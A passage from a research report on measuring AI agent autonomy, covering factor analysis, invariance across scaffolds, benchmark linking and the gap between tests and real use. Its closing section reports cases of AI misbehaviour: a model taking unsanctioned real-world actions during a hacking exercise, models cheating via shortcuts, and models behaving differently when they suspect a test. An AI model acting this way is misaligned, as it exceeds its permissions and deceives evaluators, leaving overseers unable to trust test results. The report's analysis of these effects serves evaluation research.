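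- **Truthfulness** was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.
- **Contextual harm** correlated at 0.65 with refusal strictness.

Even here, the number of factors depended on the method. Parallel analysis gave three factors when based on shared variance and two when based on total variance.

This is a closer analogy to human relationship than any capability study, since an agent's tendency to ask for approval is also a behaviour. Refusal strictness also shows that neither end of a factor has to be good. An agent that asks before every risky action might likewise ask before many safe ones. But these were chat models answering single prompts, with no tools or approval rules, so the three factors are not direct evidence of how many dimensions agent autonomy has.

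### How many agents a study needs

AI researchers usually have many test questions but few systems to test, whereas psychologists often have thousands of people and a few dozen questions. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) cites a warning from Jiang and colleagues (2026) that 30 test takers are too few to estimate the properties of individual test questions well.

Adding more tasks doesn't make up for having too few agents. Bulut analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, each with 500 tasks. The 83,000 results gave very precise scores for individual runs, with a reliability of 0.99, but they came from only 111 models. Factor analysis relies on differences between agents, so the number of agents limits it even when each agent's score is precise.

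With 30 agents, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of about 0.17 to 0.73. The only sign of dataset B's three dimensions is the difference between its correlations of 0.5 and 0.6, which is too small to detect reliably with so few agents. The dimensions of dataset A would also be difficult to find, because its second and third eigenvalues are 1.6, and random data from 30 agents often give a second eigenvalue of about that size.

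*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one component accounts for 90% of the variance in the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, and uses the Kaiser rule to conclude that there is a single factor. The 90% reflects very high correlations in that sample, but 19 models are too few to show much about smaller factors.

Building many agents from a few models doesn't solve the problem either. If 200 agents are built from five models, the five model averages can vary in at most four independent ways, however many indicators there are.

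Jiang and colleagues advise researchers to simulate data from their own fitted model and check whether the analysis recovers that model, as Bulut did. An autonomy researcher could assume three dimensions with plausible correlations, generate many samples of 30 agents, and count how often parallel analysis finds three factors. If it finds three in only a fifth of the samples, finding one factor in the real data is little evidence against three dimensions. The simulation is most useful before data collection, when the researcher can still add agents.

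Nobody seems to have published a factor analysis of an autonomy scale. Cihon and colleagues' ratings of ten AutoGen applications on five attributes can serve as a very small example. The first eigenvalue is 2.63, or 53% of the variance, and the second is 1.05. The Kaiser rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, would keep two. But with only ten applications, unrelated ratings would often give a first eigenvalue above 2 and usually a second above 1.05, so the evidence for the first factor is weak and there is no good evidence for a second.

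Loadings on the first component range from 0.55 to 0.90 for actions, environment, orchestration and human-in-the-loop, but observability loads at −0.62. Applications that rate as more autonomous on the other four attributes tend to rate as less autonomous on observability, because their developers provide more ways to see what the agent is doing. If this held in a larger sample, adding all five attributes into one total would partly cancel out the differences the total is supposed to measure.

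## Testing whether scores compare across scaffolds

Pooling agents from different scaffolds can add a factor unrelated to autonomy. *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* (Meredith, 1993) gives an example from twelve cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men. When the analysis ignored sex, three factors fitted poorly and four fitted acceptably, but the fourth made sense only to someone who knew that it represented differences between the women and the men. A factor analysis of agents from two scaffolds could likewise produce a "dimension" that only reflects which scaffold each agent runs in.

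Even with the right factors, a score of 3 in one scaffold may not mean the same as a 3 in another. Measurement invariance holds when the same score means the same thing across scaffolds.

### The definition and the ladder

With x for an agent's scores, η for its autonomy and g for its scaffold, Meredith's definition is:

F(x | η, g) = F(x | η)

F is the distribution of scores. Among agents that are equally autonomous, F should be the same for every scaffold, including its spread as well as its average.

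Researchers usually test the condition by fitting the reflective model described earlier, with an intercept added, in each scaffold:

x = τ + λη + ε

The intercept τ is the expected score when autonomy is zero. Researchers then require more and more of the model to be equal across scaffolds, and check at each rung whether it still fits:

| Rung | What has to be equal | What researchers can then compare |
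|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of factors, and which indicators belong to each | Only the general structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Correlations between dimensions, and differences between agents within each scaffold |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average autonomy in different scaffolds |
| Strict | Also the variance of ε | Decisions about individual agents that depend on a cutoff |

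If the indicators fail even the first test of invariance, they may be measuring different constructs, and *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* rules out comparing scores at all.

Many studies stop at the third rung, but Meredith argues that fairness requires the fourth. Suppose a regulator imposes extra oversight on agents that score above 4, and two agents in different scaffolds both have a true score of 3. If measurement error is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first agent's scaffold and 1 in the second's, the first agent has about a 2% chance of scoring above 4 and the second about 16%.

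Failures of scalar invariance are easy to miss. Suppose an indicator is the share of steps an agent takes without asking, with a loading of 0.1 in both scaffolds. The intercept is 0.4 in scaffold A, which asks for approval by default, and 0.6 in scaffold B, which approves many actions by default. If one agent in each scaffold has an autonomy of 1, the agent in A will take 50% of its steps without asking and the agent in B will take 70%. A researcher who applied A's equation to both would give the agent in B an autonomy of 3 ((0.7 − 0.4)/0.1), which is two units too high.

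The researcher could still compare improvements across scaffolds, because a model that is one unit more autonomous adds ten percentage points in either one. If B's loading were only 0.05, the same model would add five points there, and even that comparison would mislead. Loadings can also look lower simply because a share can't exceed 100%. Agents reach that limit at an autonomy of 4 in B and 6 in A, so a sample of very autonomous agents would flatten the slope in B first.

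### When the gap is real

Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how far an agent works without its user. By that definition, the agent in scaffold B is more autonomous, because its user has fewer actions to approve, and the example was wrong to assume that the two agents were equally autonomous. If each case is a model together with its scaffold, the approval default is part of what is being measured, and adjusting the intercepts to close the gap would remove a true difference.

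The gap is bias only if autonomy means a property of the model that stays the same across scaffolds, such as a tendency to proceed without asking when it could ask. In that case, B's default inflates the score without changing the tendency. Researchers therefore can't interpret a failed invariance test until they have decided whether they are measuring such a property.

Some gaps between scaffolds are bias under either definition. Suppose an agent reads 18 files, edits one, and asks its user before deleting another. Scaffold A logs 20 steps, so the agent took 95% of them without asking. Scaffold B logs all the reading as one step, so the agent took two of three steps, or 67%, without asking. The agent behaved the same way in both cases, and counting steps the same way would remove the gap.

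Hirschfeld and von Brachel explain in *Multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis* that if the relation between construct and score isn't stable, a difference in average scores could come from the construct or from that relation. To tell which, researchers need to know something about how the scaffolds work.

### How much of an agent's ability depends on the scaffold

Nearly all published comparisons of scaffolds measure task success, which is evidence of capability rather than autonomy. They do show how large scaffold effects can be.

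*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed public results for 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified from 2023 to 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine scaffolds and resolved between 168 and 317 of the 500 issues, a range of 29.8 percentage points, compared with only 8.8 points across the top thirty submissions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher on the same suite in its developer's scaffold than in SWE-agent, a widely used open scaffold.

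A range depends heavily on the worst scaffold anyone tried. Bulut instead estimates how much of the variance in ability lies with the model, the scaffold and the particular pair of the two:

ability = model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect

| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed runs | 35 | 81% (54 to 93) | 14% (2 to 39) | 5% (2 to 14) |
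| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% (82 to 93) | 8% (4 to 14) | 4% (2 to 6) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, crossed runs | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The figures in brackets are 95% intervals, where Bulut gives them. The first row is hard to trust because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. If a model has run only in its developer's scaffold, and that scaffold has run only that model, the results can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. The second row keeps only runs whose model appears in at least two scaffolds and whose scaffold appears with at least two models. That leaves ten models and ten scaffolds, so the intervals are wide, and the scaffold's share could be anywhere from negligible to well over a third.

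Terminal-Bench 2.0, a suite of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, is better suited to the question. All submissions to its leaderboard go through the same evaluation software and are supposed to include five attempts at each task, and over half the models appear in more than one scaffold. The model's share is also high there, and the intervals are much narrower.

These percentages depend on which models and scaffolds are in the sample. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, tested three models in two scaffolds across eight scientific domains. Scaffold choice accounted for 1.5% of the explained variance in task success, while the models' measured reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%. Both scaffolds were standard ways of letting a model call tools in a loop, so they differed too little to explain much of the variance.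 Scaffold choice could account for much more in a sample of commercial products whose scaffolds ranged from elaborate to almost nonexistent.

### Can a fixed correction remove the scaffold?

If each scaffold raised or lowered every model's ability by a fixed amount, researchers could estimate that amount and subtract it. Ge and colleagues assume this when they add a model's ability to a scaffold's. They compared eight ways of combining the two on held-out SWE-bench Verified results. Simple addition had an AUC of 0.939, and none of the alternatives beat it, including one that let each model have its own sensitivity to scaffolds.

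That result is weaker support than it sounds, because the comparison could barely distinguish very different assumptions. Using only the larger of the two abilities, or only the smaller, gave 0.937. Bulut's analysis suggests that this is because the model can rank tasks within a single run only by their difficulty. Most of the success in predicting individual results therefore comes from knowing which tasks are hard, and a mistake about how ability is composed would hardly show.

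Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether model and scaffold effects add, by checking whether the gap between two scaffolds stays the same when the model changes. The gap changed significantly in six of nine tests, after correction for multiple testing. In two cases the order of the scaffolds reversed. EPAM's agent did slightly better than Agentless, a scaffold with a mostly fixed procedure, when both ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but much worse when both ran GPT-4o, a change of 15.1 percentage points in the gap. Liu and colleagues conclude that no fixed correction for the scaffold could recover a ranking of the models from these submissions.

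Their additive fit is weaker evidence for the other side than it looks. It explained 98.9% of the variation in average scores, but it used 16 parameters to fit 20 averages. A fit like that would explain about 79% of the variation even if the scores were random numbers.

Bulut also rejects strict addition of model and scaffold effects on both suites, though the pair effect is small on average. Its 5% share is compatible with frequent reversals, because scaffolds differ less than models do. If the effects are normally distributed, Bulut's variances for the crossed SWE-bench runs imply that the ranking of two scaffolds will reverse about 24% of the time when the model changes, and the ranking of two models will reverse about 11% of the time when the scaffold changes. Bulut observed model rankings reverse in 2 of 15 comparisons, close to the 11% estimate.

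The additive model predicts capability and ranks AI models fairly well, but it is poor at identifying the best scaffold. For Terminal-Bench runs whose model and scaffold had both appeared elsewhere, Bulut's predictions missed the success rate by 4.1 percentage points on average. Bulut also estimated 25 models' effects without using any runs in Terminus 2, the suite's reference scaffold, and the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the models' abilities in Terminus 2. Ge and colleagues warn that the additive model may stop working as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds.

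The pair effect includes run-to-run noise and anything the labels hide, such as a new version of a scaffold, as well as true interaction. For example, three submissions that all paired EPAM's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 198, 277 and 314 issues. Bad records can also inflate the pair effect. Two runs had task-level files that did not match their reported scores, and including those runs would have raised the pair variance more than fivefold.

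Both Bulut and Ge et al. give each task the same difficulty in every scaffold. If a web browser made some tasks easier but not others, their models could represent that only as a change in overall ability. Their analyses therefore assume invariance at the level of individual tasks without testing it.

### When the scaffold makes the decisions

A scaffold can also handle so much of a task that the score no longer depends on the model. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found this with ComtradeBench, a suite some of them had helped build. An agent must collect trade records from an unreliable simulated data service. It has to fetch every page, retry after errors, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the rest.

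In the original version, the scaffold did all of this automatically and the model filled in a template. Two frontier models, Kimi and Claude, each scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring rule was also faulty. It checked the format of a submission and the agent's account of its own work, but not whether the records were correct, so a set of invented records got the same score as the correct ones.

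Zhang and colleagues then changed the scaffold and the scoring rule separately, using seven models on one task:

| | Original scoring | Scored against the true records |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold makes the decisions | All seven models get 0.987 | All seven get 1.000 |
| Model makes the decisions | From 0.000 to 0.948 | From 0.000 to 1.000 |

Better scoring alone showed no differences between the seven models, because they had all submitted identical files. Returning the decisions to the models separated their scores, but the original scoring rule still misjudged some results, giving Llama 3.3 70B 0.523 for submissions that contained none of the right records. With both changes, the scores of eight models across five tasks ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B.

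In terms of the ladder, the original scaffold had a loading of zero, because a model's score did not depend on how good it was at these decisions. Adjusting the intercepts therefore could not have made the two versions comparable.

The zeros also need careful interpretation. Llama scored zero in the full version because it submitted an empty file, but it collected about 83% of the records when the scaffold handled the clerical work and left it only the choice between retrying and skipping after an error. The full version gave models more decisions and more clerical work, and the score combined the two. The retry-or-skip version had a different flaw. No model chose to skip in any of 120 runs, so that choice couldn't distinguish between models.

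This experiment is about task success, but it also shows that decision sophistication is ambiguous. No person approved anything in either version, so the share of steps taken without asking would be 100% for both versions and for the script. The language model's share of decisions, however, rose from almost none to all. A scale that compares the agent with its user would score the two versions the same, but one that compares the model with its scaffold would put them at opposite ends. Raters need to know which comparison they are scoring. The comparison with the user seems more relevant to oversight, because a user who is never consulted is in the same position whether a model or a fixed rule decided to retry.

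Zhang and colleagues also ran three models in the four scaffolds supplied with τ-bench, the customer service suite. Each figure is the share of the same 15 retail tasks that the agent completed:

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot (with worked examples) | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act (actions only) | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
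| ReAct (written reasoning before each action) | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

All three models did worst with ReAct, which is the most convincing pattern in the results. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in one scaffold and came last in another, so a leaderboard's choice of scaffold could decide the ranking, but these changes in order could easily be noise. GPT-4o's score fell by 0.267 between the tool-calling and ReAct scaffolds, a difference of only four tasks. None of the three models showed a statistically significant difference between its best and worst scaffolds, and when Zhang and colleagues repeated one cell of the table with nothing changed, the score moved by 0.133.

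### A test for an autonomy scale

All these results concern whether agents complete tasks. No published study appears to have tested whether an autonomy scale works the same way across scaffolds. Model effects may not dominate autonomy scores as they dominate capability scores, because approval rules are often part of the scaffold. Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume invariance even between language models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data.

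A good test would run the same models in every scaffold, on the same tasks, with a scripted user who approves everything and gives no hints. The scaffolds should differ in known ways. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which classifies coding agents by their source code, suggests holding the model constant and comparing agents that have the same tools but different control loops, or the same loop but different ways of shortening their history. For autonomy, researchers would also have to control the approval rule, and they would need two experiments to do so.

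In the first, every scaffold has the same approval rule and so gives the agent the same permission. If code inspection still gives one scaffold a higher human relationship score, something is wrong with the inspection. Differences in logs are harder to interpret, because another part of the scaffold, such as its prompt, might make the agent ask for approval less often. Reading a sample of runs would show whether the agent behaved differently or the software only recorded the same behavior differently.

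In the second, researchers make the same change to the approval rule in each scaffold and change nothing else. The score on a permission scale should then change by the same amount in every scaffold. If going from "always ask" to "never ask" raised the score by two points in one scaffold and one point in another, the loadings would differ between the scaffolds.

The researchers would then fit the models in order, from least to most constrained. With nine indicators, three dimensions and two scaffolds, requiring equal loadings across scaffolds removes six free parameters, and requiring equal intercepts as well removes six more. If the fit gets clearly worse at either step, the researchers would reject the equality added at that step.

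The standard method of testing invariance compares separate groups of people, but here the same models appear in every scaffold. Researchers should therefore treat the scores as repeated measurements, as they would if they had tested the same people twice. Agent studies may also have too few models. *Exchange and Communal Orientations (ECO) scale* describes an invariance test of a questionnaire on 456 people in Poland and 441 in the United States, whereas an autonomy study might have 30 reasonably independent models. With so few, a test can easily miss a real difference between scaffolds.

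It is more informative to estimate the difference and decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. If 30 models each run in both scaffolds, and the change in a model's share of unapproved steps has a standard deviation of 0.15, the average change has a 95% interval of about ±0.06. A test this precise would easily detect the gap of 0.2 between scaffolds A and B but could miss a gap of 0.05. The precision comes from running the same models in both scaffolds, which cancels out stable differences between models.

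A finding of invariance would apply only to the groups tested. Meredith notes that a test can be invariant between men and women but not once researchers also divide them by age. Similarly, scores from two scaffolds could be comparable under default settings but not under customers' settings or after an update.

This procedure suits reflective indicators, such as how often an agent settles on a plan without asking. Formative indicators, such as the approval setting itself, have no loadings to compare, so researchers have to check that the categories mean the same thing in every scaffold. AutoGen's "never" setting means that nobody reviews what the agent does, while Claude Code's auto mode uses software that can block actions. No statistical test will detect a rater's decision to give these two settings the same score.

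### Checking single indicators

When a whole scale fails, the fault may lie in one or two indicators. An indicator shows differential item functioning if agents with equal autonomy but different scaffolds have different expected scores on it. With decision points as the items, the item response model from earlier in the report needs one extra term:

logit P(goes ahead) = tendency − threshold − shift

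The tendency is the agent's general inclination to act without asking, and the threshold is how strongly the decision point warrants a question. The shift is zero in scaffold A, and in scaffold B it is the amount that scaffold adds to this one item.

Suppose an agent with a tendency of 1 faces a decision about deleting a file, with a threshold of 1. In scaffold A, it deletes the file 50% of the time. Scaffold B's prompt tells agents to confirm deletions, which shifts the threshold up by 2, and the same agent deletes the file only 12% of the time. If nine other decision points have no shift, the average over all ten falls by less than four percentage points, despite the large difference on deletions. Shifts in opposite directions could cancel out completely in the average.

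To find such items, researchers compare agents matched on the rest of the scale. Cheung's *Measurement Invariance* (2025) lists several methods. One uses the modification index, which estimates how much the fit would improve if a single loading or intercept were allowed to differ. Another, the alignment method, searches for a solution in which most indicators are nearly invariant and a few differ a lot. Nine indicators have 18 loadings and intercepts, so testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about one false alarm even if the scale were perfectly invariant. Liu and colleagues' correction for multiple tests would suit this situation too.

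Matching works only if the scaffold doesn't distort the other indicators. Suppose three indicators each have a loading of 0.1, and scaffold B raises all three by 0.2. The scores would be the same if agents in B were two units more autonomous, and no statistical method can separate the two explanations. If B raised only one indicator, that indicator would stand out. Researchers therefore need at least one indicator that they have good reason to think is unaffected by the scaffold, preferably because they have changed the scaffold and found that the indicator stayed the same.

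Groups can still be compared when one indicator is biased. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, use mood ratings from Minnesota and China to describe how full or partial invariance puts two groups on a common scale. Under partial invariance, researchers let the biased indicators differ between groups and use the others to link the scales.

How to handle a flagged indicator depends on the score's purpose. Someone comparing the two models' tendencies should let the deletion item differ between scaffolds, or drop it. A company choosing between the two products should keep the item unchanged, because scaffold B's users will be asked before the agent deletes their files.

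## Comparing scores across evaluation suites and with real use

An agent can get different autonomy scores on different evaluation suites, even with the same scaffold, because the suites differ in their tasks and in whether the agent can consult anyone.

### How suites differ

Most agent suites are weighted towards programming. Wang and colleagues, who measured autonomy as the most complex task an agent handles reliably, also matched 43 suites containing 72,342 tasks to a US government database of occupations. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the examples, although they estimate that 88% of management work is digital. An agent might consult people much more often about budgets than about code, and few of these suites would show the difference.

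The number of tasks is a poor guide to breadth. WebShop has 12,251 online shopping tasks and touches 8.7% of the work domains, while GDPval has 220 tasks and touches 47.8%.

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to ask for help. If it asks its user a question once every 50 steps, it will average 0.2 questions per task in a suite of 10-step tasks and 4 per task in a suite of 200-step tasks. Counting questions per step would fix that, but differences in tools are harder to adjust for. An agent with a web browser can look up a file format that it would otherwise have to ask about, and an agent that can't delete files never has to decide whether to ask before deleting one. Lassiter and Bent note that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs nine suites, from web navigation to customer service, through one shared piece of software. This makes the runs more consistent, but each suite still has its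 own tasks.

### Suites with nobody to consult

In an evaluation suite with no human, every agent takes all its steps without consulting anyone, so all the agents get the same score for human relationship, whatever they would do with a user present. For example, to run a coding agent that asks before every action, researchers have to make the software approve every request automatically, and the agent then acts just as it would with no approval rule.

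Without automatic approval, an agent that asks people questions can score as less capable than it is. Suppose an agent could solve 70% of the tasks, but on one task in five it stops to ask a question that nobody answers. If those tasks are no easier or harder than the rest, it solves only 56%.

A suite can also include many simulated people without any of them overseeing the agent. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which agents haggle over fruit or decide whether to join a strike. The other characters bargain or cooperate with the agent but do not supervise it.

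Six suites, as researchers normally run them, compare as follows:

| Suite | Whom the agent can consult | What its score shows about human relationship |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Nobody | Nothing |
| METR's time horizon tasks | Nobody | Nothing |
| ComtradeBench | Nobody | Nothing |
| Concordia contest | Simulated characters, but no supervisor | Nothing about oversight |
| τ-bench | A simulated customer | Very little, because an agent can act without a required confirmation and still pass |
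| DelegationBench | A user who can approve or deny actions | Whether the agent acts without required approval |

Only DelegationBench scores the human relationship directly. Even there, violations were so rare that most agents would get nearly the same score.

Wang and colleagues found that skills involving other people were largely absent from the 43 suites they examined, so probably only a minority of suites give the agent someone to consult. This evidence is indirect because they classified what the tasks were about, not whom the agent could ask.

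Researchers can get a score for permission by adding an approval rule to an existing suite and counting the actions that would have needed a person's approval, as Kolluri and colleagues did. To measure how often an agent chooses to ask, they also need a user who answers.

### Linking two suites

Researchers can put scores from two suites on one scale if they have run some of the same agents on both. Suppose these shared agents average 50 on suite A, with a standard deviation of 10, and 30 on suite B, with a standard deviation of 20. Linear linking matches scores that are the same number of standard deviations from the mean:

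score on B = 30 + 20 × (score on A − 50) / 10

A score of 60 on A is one standard deviation above the mean, so it corresponds to 50 on B.

The average scores on A and B have to come from the same agents. If B's average of 30 came from newer agents that would have averaged 60 on A, then a 60 on A would correspond to a 30 on B. The link is also imprecise when few agents have been tested on both suites. With ten shared agents and a correlation of 0.9 between the suites, the linked score of 50 has a 95% interval of roughly 42 to 58.

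Linking also requires both suites to measure the same property. The formula works for any two sets of numbers, even success rates and approval rates. The correlation between the suites can help show whether they measure different properties. If it is only 0.3, agents that score 60 on A will average about 36 on B, not the linked score of 50. If both suites are reliable, a correlation that low means they measure different things. Researchers can also calculate the link separately for each scaffold. If a 60 on A corresponds to 50 on B in one scaffold and 40 in another, no single link is right for both.

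Conversion fails sooner for a suite with no human, because its scores for human relationship have a standard deviation of zero. The formula would therefore convert every score from another suite to the same number.

### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extend linking to many benchmarks at once. The work comes from the research group Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and fitted this equation:

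score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The logistic function σ turns the result into a share between 0 and 1. This is the item response model from earlier in the report, with whole benchmarks in place of tasks and an added slope. It can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, if other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

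They put GPT-5 at 2.65 and GPT-4o at 1.77. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 3, the equation would predict scores of 79% for GPT-5 and 22% for GPT-4o.

The equation assumes that capability is one-dimensional. This works fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding suite SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe capability. They cite an analysis of essentially the same data that found a second component, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which its author called "Claudiness".

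The scale also predicts METR's time horizons well (R² = 0.85), which is more evidence that it measures capability. To measure autonomy with the same method, researchers would have to replace success rates with something like the share of decisions an agent makes without asking, and build a separate scale for each dimension.

The cases shared between suites would also have to be whole agents with fixed approval rules, because a model alone has no human relationship score. Many of the scores Ho and colleagues used came from outside sources, which generally ran different models in different scaffolds. That may be tolerable when measuring capability, but it could easily hide differences in permission.

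### Profiles from labelled tasks

In another approach, measurement layouts, researchers label each task with what it demands. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond the high score* that this is useful because a system that scores 30% in one domain and 80% in another isn't necessarily better at the second, as the tasks there may be easier. They also analysed a contest meant to test cooperation between AI agents, and found that the top entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that didn't call for cooperation.

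*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. Each task is labelled with its demands, such as the number of objects to remember in a memory test. A statistical model compares these demands with the agent's abilities, and infers a profile of those abilities from the agent's results. The method takes difficulty from the labels, whereas ordinary item response models estimate it from the results.

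When a task has several demands, researchers have to decide how to combine them. Suppose an agent has an ability of 3 in planning and 1 in persuasion, and a task demands 2 of each. Ability minus demand is +1 for planning and −1 for persuasion. If a strength can make up for a weakness, the average difference is zero and the agent has a 50% chance of success. If the weakest ability sets the limit, the difference is −1 and the chance is 27%. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula with a setting that moves between these extremes.

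In the Concordia contest, 25 teams built scaffolds around the same model, Gemma 2. Before the contest, the organisers tagged the scenarios with the abilities they expected to matter, such as persuasion and negotiation. The measurement layouts suggested that persuasion was the main ability separating the best agents from a baseline agent.

I would not put much weight on that result.

Smith and colleagues show profiles only for agents whose held-out scores the layouts predicted reasonably well (an R² of at least 0.35). The layouts predicted scores about as well as linear regression and less well than XGBoost, a standard machine learning method. For some agents, every method did worse than guessing the agent's average score.

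The organisers fixed the tags in advance, but the layouts used only those that went with lower scores, so the remaining tags look like demands partly because of that selection. According to the tags listed for the contest's five settings, every setting except haggling requires persuasion, so skill at persuasion is hard to distinguish from anything else that sets haggling apart.

Prunty and colleagues' study shows how hard it can be to label test questions by the abilities they require. Two language models rated over 19,500 questions from 0 to 5 on 18 abilities. The two models' ratings barely agreed on two of the abilities, so the researchers dropped those. They merged the other 16 into eight because questions that required a lot of one ability often required a lot of others.

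Autonomy labels could have the same problem. If the long tasks in a suite are also the ones with risky actions, no analysis can separate the effects of length and risk on whether an agent asks for approval. The suite would need short tasks with risky actions and long tasks without them. Raters would also need to agree on labels such as how reversible an action is and how much of the plan the instructions leave open. The outcome would have to be whether the agent went ahead without asking, not whether it succeeded, so the profile would describe tendencies instead of abilities.

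### From tests to real use

Prunty and colleagues say that pre-deployment tests often fail to predict performance in real use, partly because real tasks have a different mix of demands. Suppose an agent goes ahead without asking on 95% of low-risk decisions and 30% of high-risk ones. In a suite where 90% of decisions are low-risk, it goes ahead 88.5% of the time. In a job where half are low-risk, it does so 62.5% of the time, although the agent hasn't changed. Reporting the two rates separately would let a company calculate the overall rate for its own mix of decisions, but that works only if the agent and its users behave the same way in the suite and on the job.

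Simulated users may not behave like real ones. The Concordia contest had no human participants, and τ-bench's customers are simulated too. A simulated user can read every request and answer immediately, whereas real users get distracted or approve things without looking. Real users also interrupt the agent, as experienced Claude Code users do, but a scripted user that approves everything never would. Running the same agent on the same tasks with both kinds of user would show how much these differences affect the results.

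Tests also usually lack real consequences. Researchers can let an agent delete any file in a sandbox, but a company would probably require approval for the same action on its own files. Some tests can still have real consequences, though. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 with internet access enabled. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

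A model may also act differently when it suspects it is being tested, for instance by asking permission more often. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic reported in November 2026 that in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

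In a small experiment, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task where it could cheat by taking a shortcut. Adding a line that called the environment a benchmark cut the share of runs with a shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards.

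These results are tentative and concern cheating rather than autonomy, but a similar effect on autonomy scores would be a serious problem for linking. If suspicion of a test lowered every agent's score on a suite by the same amount, linking would remove the effect. In these results, the gap between the two models was 23 percentage points without the added line and 46 with it, so no single correction would work for both.

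The most direct check is to compare how agents make one kind of decision in a suite and in real use. For example, researchers could measure the share of file deletions that each agent makes without asking, under the same approval settings in both places. This would avoid comparing turn durations with time horizons, which measure different things. If both measurements put the agents in the same order, the suite would be useful for ranking them on that decision, even if all of them asked more often in the suite.
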